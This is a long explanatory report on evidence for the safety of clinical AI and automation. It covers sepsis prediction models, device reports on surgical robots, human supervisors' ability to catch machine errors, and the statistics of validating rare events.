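Johnson & Johnson withdrew Sedasys in 2016, citing poor sales. Observers also pointed to opposition from anaesthetists, doctors' preference for deeper sedation than the machine was allowed to give, and the cost of the human backup. None of these is a safety failure. But few clinics bought the machine, and it was for healthy patients only, so there is little evidence of how well its rules would work in an unforeseen event.

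### The first Epic sepsis model

Learned systems have a much larger record in predicting sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages the body's own organs. Epic Systems, a supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals began using it. The model, a logistic regression, computed a risk score from the patient's health record.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospitalisations in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Becker's Hospital Review reported that the model ranked patients correctly 63% of the time, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had stated (*Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*), and that it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases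 (*Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*).

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was defined. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that it identified sepsis from billing codes, which are imprecise about when the illness began. A model can do well against such codes and still warn too late to help the patient. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reports a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

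The model's predictors also included antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the model's output partly reflected that suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) reports that the model did not seem to extract more from the data than clinicians did. In Endsley's terms, much of the model's apparent projection came from clinicians' comprehension.

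TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness* describes a comparison of Epic's model with three simple scores based on written rules. One of them, SIRS, counts abnormal values of temperature, heart rate, breathing and white blood cells. Epic's model was more accurate at high thresholds, but it was less timely and missed more cases than SIRS.

### The revised model

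Epic released a second version in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on data from their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, and more than 100 health care organisations still ran the first version.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The new version performed better in all four, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It still performed fairly well when the researchers counted only predictions made before a clinician had ordered antibiotics, cultures or a lactate test.

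Two other teams evaluated the new version with its scores hidden from clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues used a version trained on local patients (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026). Tuttle, Maas and colleagues used the general version without tuning (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, preprint, 2026).

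| Evaluation | AUROC per stay | AUROC per prediction | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.86 (next 4 hours) | 60% | 13–26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 0.89 | 0.84 (next 8 hours) | 82% | 11% |
| Tuttle and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.62 (next 8 hours) | 62% | 14.5% |

The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and the two AUROC columns evaluate these scores differently. The per-stay analysis is based on whether the score was ever high before sepsis began, and the per-prediction analysis is based on whether sepsis follows a given score within hours. The per-prediction analysis is more relevant to a nurse who has just received an alert. In the data from Tuttle and colleagues, sepsis followed only 4% of positive predictions in time, or 24 false alerts for every true one.

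They also found that the analysis per stay overstates the model's performance. For patients with sepsis, it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so it leaves out false alerts on earlier days. Patients without sepsis had little time to set off a false alert because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. The value of 0.62 is probably too low for hospitals that tune the model, but analysis per stay should bias results in the same direction everywhere.

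Many hospitals mute an alert for some hours after it has sounded. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing, because early false alerts had muted later correct ones. A false blood pressure alarm can mute a later correct one in the same way, whatever produces the signal.

The headline figures also leave out patients the model could not score. The model gives no reliable prediction in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded 30.1% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60% of the remaining cases, it caught only about 42% of all cases. A given score also means different things at different sites. To catch 60% of the cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory needed one of 37.

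In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the model performed worst in intensive care, where patients were most complicated. Its AUROC per prediction was 0.76 there, compared with 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.90 in the emergency department. The overall AUROC per stay ranged from 0.85 to 0.94, depending on which of three official definitions of sepsis was used. For patients admitted after an operation, it varied far more, from 0.60 to 0.91, so whether the model works for surgical patients depends largely on the definition of sepsis.

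### An unforeseen event in 24 hospitals

When COVID-19 arrived, hospitals were using the first Epic model, which could not have been trained on cases of the disease. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first case. The number of patients fell by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634, because hospitals had cancelled planned surgery, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363.

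The drop in patient numbers explains part of the rise in the alert rate, since the remaining patients were sicker on average, but not all of it. Even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the others would have produced only the original 953 alerts. The additional 410 must have come from sicker patients, the model's response to the new disease, or both.

The researchers did not measure accuracy, so the number of wrong alerts cannot be determined from these data. Many COVID-19 patients were in real danger, but hospitals had designed their response to sepsis alerts around bacterial infections, so even a correct alert was of limited use if it led to the wrong treatment. The model had no way to flag an unfamiliar condition. Nurses noticed the large number of alerts, and the University of Michigan switched them off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19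 patient.

A written rule such as SIRS would have done little better. COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, which are both SIRS criteria, so SIRS alerts would probably have risen too. The rule's advantage is that a doctor could have read it and seen why the alerts had risen.

### Whether sepsis alerts save lives

*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death where hospitals used alerts. This is weak evidence for learned systems, judging by *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a review in which only four of the 36 studies used machine learning and only six were randomised trials. Hospitals that install an alert often train staff and speed up their laboratories at the same time, so comparing death rates before and after cannot isolate the alert's effect. Wong and colleagues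 did not set out to measure deaths, so the better accuracy of the new Epic model is not yet evidence that more patients survive.

### Reports on surgical robots

Evidence of surgical device failures usually reaches the public through MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports. Manufacturers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. In *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery*, Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues (2016) analysed 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations. *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, a later review, still treats this as the most comprehensive analysis.

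The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Most malfunctions were mechanical or electrical, such as pieces of an instrument falling into the patient (1,557 reports) or electric arcs from an instrument (1,111). In another 1,078 reports, instruments moved without a command, switched themselves on or off, or did not work at all. In those cases, two patients died and 52 were injured. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern in newer data, with hardware failures during surgery making up 304 of 546 events from 2017 to 2021.

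The 536 reports of system errors are the most useful ones here because they show what happened when the robot followed a written safety rule, which was to stop when it detected a fault it could not correct. Staff then had to restart the system in 43% of these cases, continue without the robot in 62%, and postpone the operation in 25% (some reports mention more than one of these). Stopping was presumably safer than continuing with a faulty arm, but it still disrupted the operation, and it worked because the surgeon could finish another way. Someone taking over from a robot that had been operating by itself would know less about what had just happened.

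### The sinus navigation system

TruDi is a navigation system for sinus surgery that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside the patient's head. Acclarent, the company that marketed it at the time, announced in 2021 that the software now used machine learning. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, an investigation from February 2026, found that the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the change, and at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events after it.

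At least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025, according to these reports. Most cases allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's position. One surgeon punctured the base of a patient's skull, and two patients had strokes after damage to a major artery. Both have sued. In one case, a lawyer told the judge that the surgeon's records showed he had "no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". Reuters could not verify the allegations.

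Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, replied that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use". It sees no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. Acclarent denies the claims in both lawsuits and says it only distributed the system and did not design or make it.

Integra has an obvious interest in this reading, but it is right about what the reports can establish. There is also reason for caution about blaming the AI, because the system already showed where an instrument was before 2021. Acclarent says the learned software identifies parts of the anatomy and calculates a path between two points that the surgeon has chosen. A wrong position could come from the new software or from a poor match between the patient's head and the scan, which can happen in any navigation system. An investigator would need the logs from each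 operation to tell which was the cause, and the increase in reports is still a good reason to look at them.

Records for other devices are just as hard to interpret. According to at least 16 reports, Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that the device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems displaying the data, but declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

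### How much autonomy cleared robots have

These records contain little about autonomous decisions because few cleared robots make any. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified the 49 surgical robots that the FDA had cleared by December 2023.

| Level | What the robot does | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
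| 2 | Carries out a preprogrammed task | 4 |
| 3 | Makes a plan for the individual patient and carries it out under supervision | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | Makes decisions with little or no human involvement | 0 |

The three robots at Level 3 mill bone for joint replacements, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Each works on a target it has mapped beforehand. Only two of the 49 robots had FDA submissions that included machine-learning software, which helped with tasks such as steering the camera.

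Other sources give higher levels. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, writes that robot-assisted surgery has reached Level 4, and mentions a gallbladder removal by an autonomous robot in 2025. He may mean SRT-H, which clipped and cut the tubes of dead pig organs and is not a cleared device. *Surgery 4.0* puts bone milling at Level 4, although Lee and colleagues place much the same process at Level 3. This disagreement is mostly about terminology, because in both descriptions a surgeon approves the plan and watches while the robot follows it, and the robot is not expected to work out what to do if the patient's blood pressure collapses.

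### Why the reports give neither rates nor causes

The number of reports $R$ depends on three quantities:

$$R=N\,p\,q$$

Here $N$ is the number of times people used the device, $p$ the probability of an event per use, and $q$ the probability that someone reports it. For TruDi, only the number of reports, $R$, is public. Reports rose from about 3 a year to about 25, but if surgeons used the system more often after 2021, or became more likely to report problems, $p$ may have risen much less or not at all.

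For surgical robots, $q$ can be roughly estimated. The database contains malfunctions for 0.46% of operations, whereas hospitals that counted their own found an average of 3%, which suggests that only about one malfunction in six or seven reached the FDA. The fraction also changes over time. Reports per operation peaked in 2013, just after the manufacturer had changed its reporting practice and the press had begun covering the subject, but Alemzadeh and colleagues found that injuries and deaths per operation had stayed roughly constant since 2007.

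Causes are also hard to extract from the reports. One report in their analysis describes an electronic fault that put the robot into an error state from which it could not recover. The team had not trained properly for this, and the surgeon decided to hold the camera by hand instead of abandoning the robotic approach. The chest operation became very long, the carbon dioxide used to inflate the chest was lost, and the patient was injured. Calling this either a machine error or a human error would be arbitrary. For 27 of the 86 deaths that the researchers reviewed individually, there was no usable information about the cause.

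These records mostly leave out events in which someone prevented harm. A nurse who hears an alarm and reconnects a breathing tube has no reason to file a report, and neither does a surgeon who distrusts the navigation screen, checks a landmark and moves the instrument away. The records therefore miss both cases where the machine helped, like the first, and cases where it was wrong, like the second.

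Sepsis records have the same gap, and it distorts the accuracy figures. A sepsis alert counts as false if early antibiotics keep the patient's organs from failing, just as a correct warning of a fall in blood pressure counts as false if the anaesthetist prevents the fall. A needless alert may also be counted as correct, because the definition of sepsis requires a culture and antibiotics, and the alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Hospitals can avoid both errors by hiding the scores from staff, as Dutta and colleagues did, but that kind of test cannot show whether the alerts help patients.

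## Studies of the people who supervise these systems

Almost every machine discussed so far relies on a person as its last safeguard. An anaesthetist can switch off a propofol controller, and an experimental suturing robot hands control back to the surgeon when its policies disagree. That person generally keeps legal responsibility too, so it matters whether people can do the job designers have left to them.

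### Four premises about the supervisor

The argument for human oversight is that a machine's error won't harm the patient because somebody will correct it first. It depends on four premises:

1. The supervisor notices that the machine is wrong.
2. The supervisor understands the situation well enough to choose a better action.
3. Enough time remains to carry out that action.
4. The supervisor can take over, which requires both the skill and access to the patient.

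The probability of a rescue is therefore a product:

$$P_{\text{rescue}}=p_{\text{notice}}\;p_{\text{understand}}\;p_{\text{time}}\;p_{\text{take over}}$$

Each factor is the probability that a premise holds, given that the earlier ones hold. If each is 90%, the supervisor prevents the harm in only 66% of cases.

Human oversight works best when an event is unforeseen for the machine but routine for the doctor, like the apnoea test. An event that is unfamiliar to both probably lowers all four factors, because the team has to work out what is happening and may then need a procedure it has rarely practised.

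### Noticing a wrong suggestion

Surgeons often fail to notice a machine's errors, even when their only task is to judge its output. STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), a summary in a surgical newsletter, describes an experiment that Morais, Godbole and colleagues published in *Surgical Endoscopy*. Nineteen surgeons judged mock AI overlays that suggested where to cut on 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder removals. They accepted 76.9% of the correct suggestions, but also 43 of the 71 wrong ones (60.6%). Their balanced accuracy was about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing.

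Suppose that these rates held in practice and that a machine made 1,000 suggestions, of which 100 were wrong.

| | Surgeon accepts | Surgeon rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 100 wrong suggestions | 61 | 39 |
| 900 correct suggestions | 692 | 208 |

Of the machine's suggestions, 10% would be wrong, and the surgeon's review would lower that share only to 8% of the suggestions accepted. Someone who accepted everything would be right 900 times out of 1,000, compared with 731 for the surgeon. Whether the review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. The surgeon rejects about five correct suggestions for every wrong one caught, which is worthwhile if a wrong cut injures the bile duct and a needless rejection takes only a minute's thought.

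The experiment has considerable limits. It collected only 71 judgements of wrong overlays, so the true acceptance rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from about 49% to 71%, and the range is wider if some surgeons are much more trusting than others. The surgeons also saw only still frames, so they lacked much of the information they would normally get from moving the tissue or watching how it responds. A careless answer would not have injured anyone, unlike in a real operation.

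Other features may have made the task easier than real supervision. The published percentages imply that about 31% of the overlays were wrong. A machine in clinical use should be wrong much less often, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare. The surgeons also had nothing else to do, whereas in a real operation they would have to judge the suggestions while operating.

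A surgeon who accepts a wrong overlay might have chosen the same place without help, so the mistake isn't always automation bias. An experiment with mammograms gives stronger evidence that the advice itself matters. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

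| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists were still wrong more than half of the time when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns includes both the benefit of correct advice and the harm of wrong advice, so it is larger than the harm alone.

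*Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites a much lower figure, from a study in which clinicians gave up their own correct decision for a computer's wrong advice in 6% of cases. The figures are compatible because the 6% appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the advice was right or the clinician was already wrong.

Supervisors can also affect how well the machine works. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 people scanned the same five patients with ultrasound, assisted by a commercial AI system. The system's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% across operators. The operators' biopsy recommendations were no better after they saw the AI's result (69.2% correct, against 69.8% before). Five patients are too few for a general conclusion about the product, but the variation shows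 why a test on curated images can mislead, since someone who scans poorly may get worse advice and be less able to recognise that it is worse.

### Watching instead of doing

A supervisor who notices an error still has to understand the situation, which is harder for someone who has only been watching. Endsley and Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system made some or all of the decisions. When the system failed, people who had left every decision to it took longer to decide for themselves. They could still perceive the relevant facts but understood less well what they meant. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to people passively receiving decisions instead of actively working them out. People who still made part of the decision themselves lost less awareness.

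If the same is true in surgery, a robot that performs 16 steps correctly may leave the surgeon poorly prepared for the 17th. Regularly involving the surgeon in decisions might help, but it would also use some of the attention the robot was meant to save.

Written explanations from a machine can create a false sense of understanding. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated the answers of five language models to 15 complex heart surgery cases. The surgeons then saw expert reference answers and could revise their ratings. They withdrew their approval in 7.6% of ratings and granted approval they had first withheld in 2.6%. For the five most important criteria, they withdrew it in 10.2%. The models had scored 0.92 out of 1 for comprehension of the case but only 0.51 for patient safety, so an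 accurate description of the patient may have made a poor recommendation more convincing. One of the models was o1, from 2024. Newer models may make fewer errors, but their remaining errors could be just as persuasive.

Other errors are hard to judge by eye. To navigate in spine surgery, a computer aligns a flat X-ray image with a three-dimensional scan taken earlier. If the alignment is slightly off, the robot can drill in the wrong place even if it moves precisely. In *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted orthopedics and neurosurgery*, Cho, Zou and colleagues (2026) review their own earlier experiments, in which people checked such alignments using several kinds of display. Participants could tell large errors from small ones better than chance, but not reliably enough for surgery. An automatic checker built by another team failed in over 6% of cases.

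### The surgeon at the console

In robotic surgery, the surgeon usually sits at a console a few metres from the patient and sees the operation through a magnified three-dimensional display. Wong and Crowe (2023), in *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery*, note that immersion in the display may reduce distraction. But it can reduce the surgeon's awareness of the room, and collisions between robot arms, the assistant and the patient are common. When the surgeon controls more instruments, the bedside staff have less to do and may become disengaged.

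The isolation becomes dangerous in an emergency. *Team members' reflections in debriefings after simulated robot-assisted surgery* (Krog, Spanager and colleagues, 2025) analysed six discussions held immediately after simulated massive bleeding from a catheter hidden beneath the kidney. In one team, the console surgeon asked whether everyone agreed that they would soon have to convert to open surgery, and nobody answered. A nurse explained that people get caught up in their own tasks and forget to reply.

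The assistant surgeon at the bedside became the link between the console surgeon and the anaesthesia staff while still handling instruments. Both anaesthesiologists in the study doubted the console surgeon's report that the bleeding had stopped, and one explained that blood can collect outside the camera's view. These findings are recollections from six Danish teams rather than measurements of awareness, but more autonomy could worsen the problem they describe. A surgeon supervising an autonomous robot from the same console would have the same narrow view of the room and would no longer be guiding the instruments by hand.

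Such doubts are also an example of good supervision, because a report based on the camera image can be wrong about anything outside it. Someone with access to other information should be just as sceptical of a machine that works from the endoscope alone.

### How long a takeover takes

Research on automated cars has the most data on how quickly people take back control from a machine. According to the review *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, and the overall mean was 2.72 seconds. Drivers reacted faster when the situation was urgent and more slowly when they had been busy with something else.

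A surgeon at the console could perhaps react as quickly as a driver if the robot still works and its instruments can solve the problem. But the 2.72-second figure would be a poor basis for designing a surgical robot. Many driving studies measure reaction time from when the car alerts the driver to take over, and a machine that doesn't detect its own error will not give an alert. A driver may also need more time to understand the traffic after grabbing the wheel.

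The takeover is much slower if the team has to operate by hand. The console surgeon must release the instruments, the staff must remove them and move the robot away, and the surgeon must scrub before touching the patient. *Emergency undocking in robotic surgery* (Ryan, Shakir and Francis, 2026) reports that this switch happens in about 1% of robotic operations and that no standard protocol for removing the robot in an emergency is in wide use.

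*Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery* gives times from simulated cardiac arrests. Removing the robot took an average of 20.8 seconds with a da Vinci system and 41.0 seconds with another system. Teams took 58.2 seconds to begin chest compressions in the first round and 31.8 seconds in the third. If a torn vessel were losing 500 millilitres of blood a minute, the patient would lose about 340 millilitres during those 41 seconds, before the surgeon had scrubbed.

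Practice helps with this kind of takeover. *Assessment and application of non-technical skills in robotic-assisted surgery* reports that 20 simulated conversions during prostate surgery reduced the time needed by 55.2%. Slower conversions also tended to have more errors, and in 70% of cases the errors were due to staff doing things in no clear order. Much of the delay therefore came from poor coordination, which an individual surgeon cannot fix by reacting quickly.

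### Losing the skill to take over

A supervisor who rarely performs a task may become worse at it. The best-known clinical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% in the three months after.

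Critics pointed out that the study compared two periods, and that something other than AI might have changed between them. The total number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterward, so the doctors may have been busier or more tired. Doctors using AI found adenomas in about 25% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Such systems usually increase detection, so the patients or working conditions had probably changed too.

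The word "deskilling" may also be premature. Doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies are unlikely to have forgotten within months what an adenoma looks like. They may have searched less carefully because they were used to a machine highlighting growths. Such a lapse of attention might be reversible within days, while a lost skill would need retraining. Testing the same doctors again after several weeks without AI would help to separate these explanations.

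Surgical trainees also risk never acquiring the skill. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* points out that a trainee who gets continuous step-by-step prompts may complete an operation without learning how its steps fit together or how to handle a failure. The review proposes testing for this by removing the guidance and seeing whether the performance lasts. A hospital could do this regularly in a simulator, with consultants as well as trainees.

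### Teams in a crisis without AI

The fair standard for judging a machine is unaided human performance, which is far from perfect. Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013), in *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, had 17 operating room teams manage 106 simulated crises, including air embolism and cardiac arrest. Each team managed half of its scenarios with written checklists and half from memory, in random order. The teams missed 23% of the life-saving steps when working from memory and 6% with the checklists.

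This is unusually strong evidence for such a cheap tool, although the study measured steps completed, not patients saved. It also supports written rules, since a checklist is a set of rules that people carry out. Like a rule-based machine, a checklist works only for events that someone foresaw. The researchers chose crises for which they had written a checklist, so a team needed only to recognise the crisis and find the right page. A team treating Li's patient might have turned to the page on bleeding, because his exhaled carbon dioxide hardly changed.

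Later studies of robotic surgery give weaker support for checklists. In *When seconds matter*, Bludevich and colleagues report that teams practising emergency conversion from robotic to open chest surgery completed the critical steps more consistently after a programme of checklists, briefings and training. The improvement cannot be credited to the checklists alone. Krog and colleagues studied teams that had a flowchart for removing the robot. Less experienced members said it helped them but also delayed them, because they mentally went through everyone's tasks before starting their own. A separate card for each role might avoid this delay.

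Software that only displayed the right checklist when several readings changed could prevent many missed steps, and it would need much less situation awareness than a system that treated the patient. Its main danger is that it could display the wrong checklist, which people under pressure may follow.

### What surgeons want from AI

Surgeons seem to prefer AI help with seeing over help with making decisions. Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues (2026), in *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?*, asked 53 surgeons and trainees to rate five functions from 1 to 5, using still images from robotic operations on the oesophagus.

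| Function | Average usefulness |
|---|---|
| Recognising anatomy | 4.57 |
| Detecting structures at risk | 4.45 |
| Answering questions about the image | 3.94 |
| Guiding decisions | 3.51 |
| Recognising the step of the operation | 3.36 |

Recognising steps received a low rating, although researchers have often tested this ability on recordings. Surgeons usually know which step they are performing, so the information is more useful to a machine that uses it as context for its alarms, or to staff outside the room.

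Three quarters of the respondents said they would be confident relying on clinically validated AI, although 79% had never used AI during an operation and 83% rated their knowledge of it as average or worse. So their confidence comes largely from trust in the validation. The respondents may have been more enthusiastic about AI than most surgeons, because the team recruited them through a course on minimally invasive surgery and then through colleagues.

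Other surveys found more disagreement. In *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level*, 20 of 55 surgeons chose AI guidance as the new robotic function they wanted most, while 17 chose it as the one they wanted least. In the German survey *Technological advancements in surgical laparoscopy considering artificial intelligence*, 81% wanted automatic defogging of the camera, 67% wanted anatomical landmarks displayed, and 57% wanted warnings of tissue damage. Defogging may be the safer investment, because a clear image helps both the surgeon and any model that uses the video, and the surgeon can immediately see whether it has worked.

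Surgeons' preferences are a poor guide to safety. Surgeons like anatomy overlays partly because they expect to be able to check them against the tissue, but the experiment with incision lines suggests they may overestimate this ability.

### Ways to help people check a machine

Cho and colleagues propose that designers plan for human checks at every stage of a robot's work, including sensing, planning and movement. A display could show where in the operating field the alignment is trustworthy, and the surgeon could preview the robot's next movement in a simulation before allowing it. If the alignment deteriorated, the robot would automatically operate more cautiously. *Human-AI Collaboration and Explainability for 2D/3D Registration Quality Assurance* (2025) proposes a learned model that estimates the quality of an alignment and explains its estimate to the operator. Such a model could catch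 errors that people overlook, but it might also give a wrong estimate with high confidence when an X-ray is unusual.

Russell Taylor, a robotics researcher at Johns Hopkins University, emphasises shared awareness within the team, clear communication of the surgeon's intentions and boundaries fitted to the individual patient, according to *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (2026). Unlike a warning, a boundary works even if nobody notices the error. But the robot places the boundary using the same alignment that guides its instruments, so one misalignment can shift both the boundary and the instruments.

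The evidence for the various remedies is very uneven:

| Remedy | What it helps with | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis checklists | Choosing the right actions | Randomised simulation: missed steps fell from 23% to 6% |
| Rehearsing the takeover | Time and coordination | Faster in repeated simulations, mostly without a comparison group |
| Shared control with visual and touch feedback | Noticing errors and correcting them early | One system for drilling into the spine outperformed both the human and the robot alone |
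| Displays of the machine's confidence | Deciding when to check | Small studies link some measures to accuracy; benefit to supervisors is uncertain |
| Written explanations | Understanding the machine's advice | Surgeons accepted plausible but wrong reasoning |
| Deciding before seeing the advice | Keeping an independent judgement | A sensible proposal that needs testing in surgery |

The evidence is strongest for checklists and rehearsal, and hospitals can adopt both without waiting for better AI. But they help mainly after someone has recognised the crisis, and people in the overlay and mammogram experiments often failed to recognise an error. Adding more warnings is an unattractive solution because staff already have too many alarms.

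Shared control is more promising because the surgeon keeps working and so loses less awareness of the situation. In the drilling study described by Cho and colleagues, the system combined a visual overlay with resistance the surgeon could feel, and it tracked the surgeon's gaze. The result may not apply to soft tissue, which moves and changes shape. In earlier work, Krieger's STAR robot used more or less automation depending on its confidence estimate, which reduced the operator's working time compared with manual control. This method works only if the confidence estimate is low when the robot is wrong.

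If surgeons gave their decision before seeing the machine's, they would have an independent opinion to compare it with. The thyroid review recommends recording both, along with the final decision. A hospital could then count how often the machine's advice led surgeons to correct a mistake and how often it led them to abandon a correct decision. The method suits decisions that can wait, such as where to make the first cut. In a sudden gas embolism, nobody has time to enter an opinion first, and the priority is usually to stop the gas.

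## What validation has to show before and after approval

The people who supervise clinical machines often miss errors, so a manufacturer also has to show that the machine itself responds acceptably to dangerous events. Testers can count successes and failures for common events, but they may never collect enough cases of rare ones and will need other kinds of evidence. Regulators in the United States and Europe ask for several of these other kinds, mostly for foreseeable events.

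### What a run without failures proves

Suppose a machine fails in a fraction $p$ of all events of some kind, and that its failures are independent. The probability that it gets through $n$ events without failing is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the failure rate at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

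Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is slightly pessimistic for small $n$, as the table shows. The last column gives the number of operations needed, on average, to observe the events if one occurs in every 10,000 operations.

| Events without a failure | Exact upper bound | Rule of three | Operations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31% | 37.5% | 80,000 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | 300,000 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% | 600,000 |
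| 300 | 1.0% | 1% | 3,000,000 |

The first row applies to SRT-H, which succeeded on all eight pig gallbladders. A robot with a 30% failure rate would still have about a 6% chance of succeeding eight times in a row.

About 30 responses without a failure are enough to show that the failure rate is below 10%. If the event occurs about once in 10,000 operations, a hospital that performs 10,000 a year would need about 30 years to observe that many responses. Because 300,000 operations produce 30 events only on average, researchers would have to follow about 395,000 to be 95% sure of getting at least 30. A single failure would raise the minimum number of responses from 29 to 46.

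The calculation is valid only if the tested events are a fair sample of later ones. Thirty embolisms in which exhaled carbon dioxide fell would be poor evidence about patients like Li's, whose level stayed steady. Nobody can define what to count for an unforeseen event.

### What can stand in for the missing cases

In a hazard analysis, engineers and clinicians list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be, and decide how to reduce the risk. FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) divides the hazards into those from the patient, the device and its use. For example, another drug may change the patient's response, a sensor may drift, or a user may stop checking.

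The guidance also covers the risk that a controller will hide bleeding by keeping blood pressure on target. FDA recommends displaying the present and past dose, with alarms if necessary, so that staff can see how much the device is intervening. Once someone has recognised such a hazard, later designers can plan for it. But relying on a hazard analysis still means assuming that unlisted events are negligible, or that the safeguards for listed events will also work for them.

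Testers check those safeguards with fault injection, which means deliberately causing faults such as a noisy signal or a failed pump. One injected fault can represent several causes, including some that nobody listed. If testers make an arterial sensor read 22 mmHg too high, the result applies whether the sensor slipped or somebody raised the operating table. But the method assumes that an unlisted event will disturb the device in a way that resembles one of the injected faults. That assumption can fail, for example during an apnoea test, when all the sensors work correctly but the machine misinterprets what they measure.

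FDA acknowledges that it may not be feasible to test every relevant scenario on animals or patients. Simulation can cover many more combinations of patients and faults. Engineers can simulate both the device and the patient, or connect the real device to a simulated patient, which also exposes delays and hardware limits. In its guidance, FDA expects manufacturers to evaluate a controller with a different patient model from the one they used to design it, because using the same model for both would hide anything the model leaves out.

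Manufacturers should also compare the model with independent data and assess whether the processes they left out could affect the results. The assumption that unlisted events won't affect them is hard to defend for a gas embolism, as the case of Li's patient shows.

A manufacturer can also introduce a device in stages, starting with a few patients under close supervision. *Evolving surgical teams in the age of artificial intelligence and robotics* (*Frontiers in Science*, 2026) recommends the IDEAL framework for surgical robots, which runs from the first idea through development, exploration and assessment to long-term monitoring. Staging limits how many patients a fault can harm before someone notices it, but it depends on unlisted events appearing early or on the supervisors being able to manage them. An event that occurs in 1 of 10,000 operations has only about a 10% chance of appearing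 in a first stage of 1,000.

### A safety case for the gas valve

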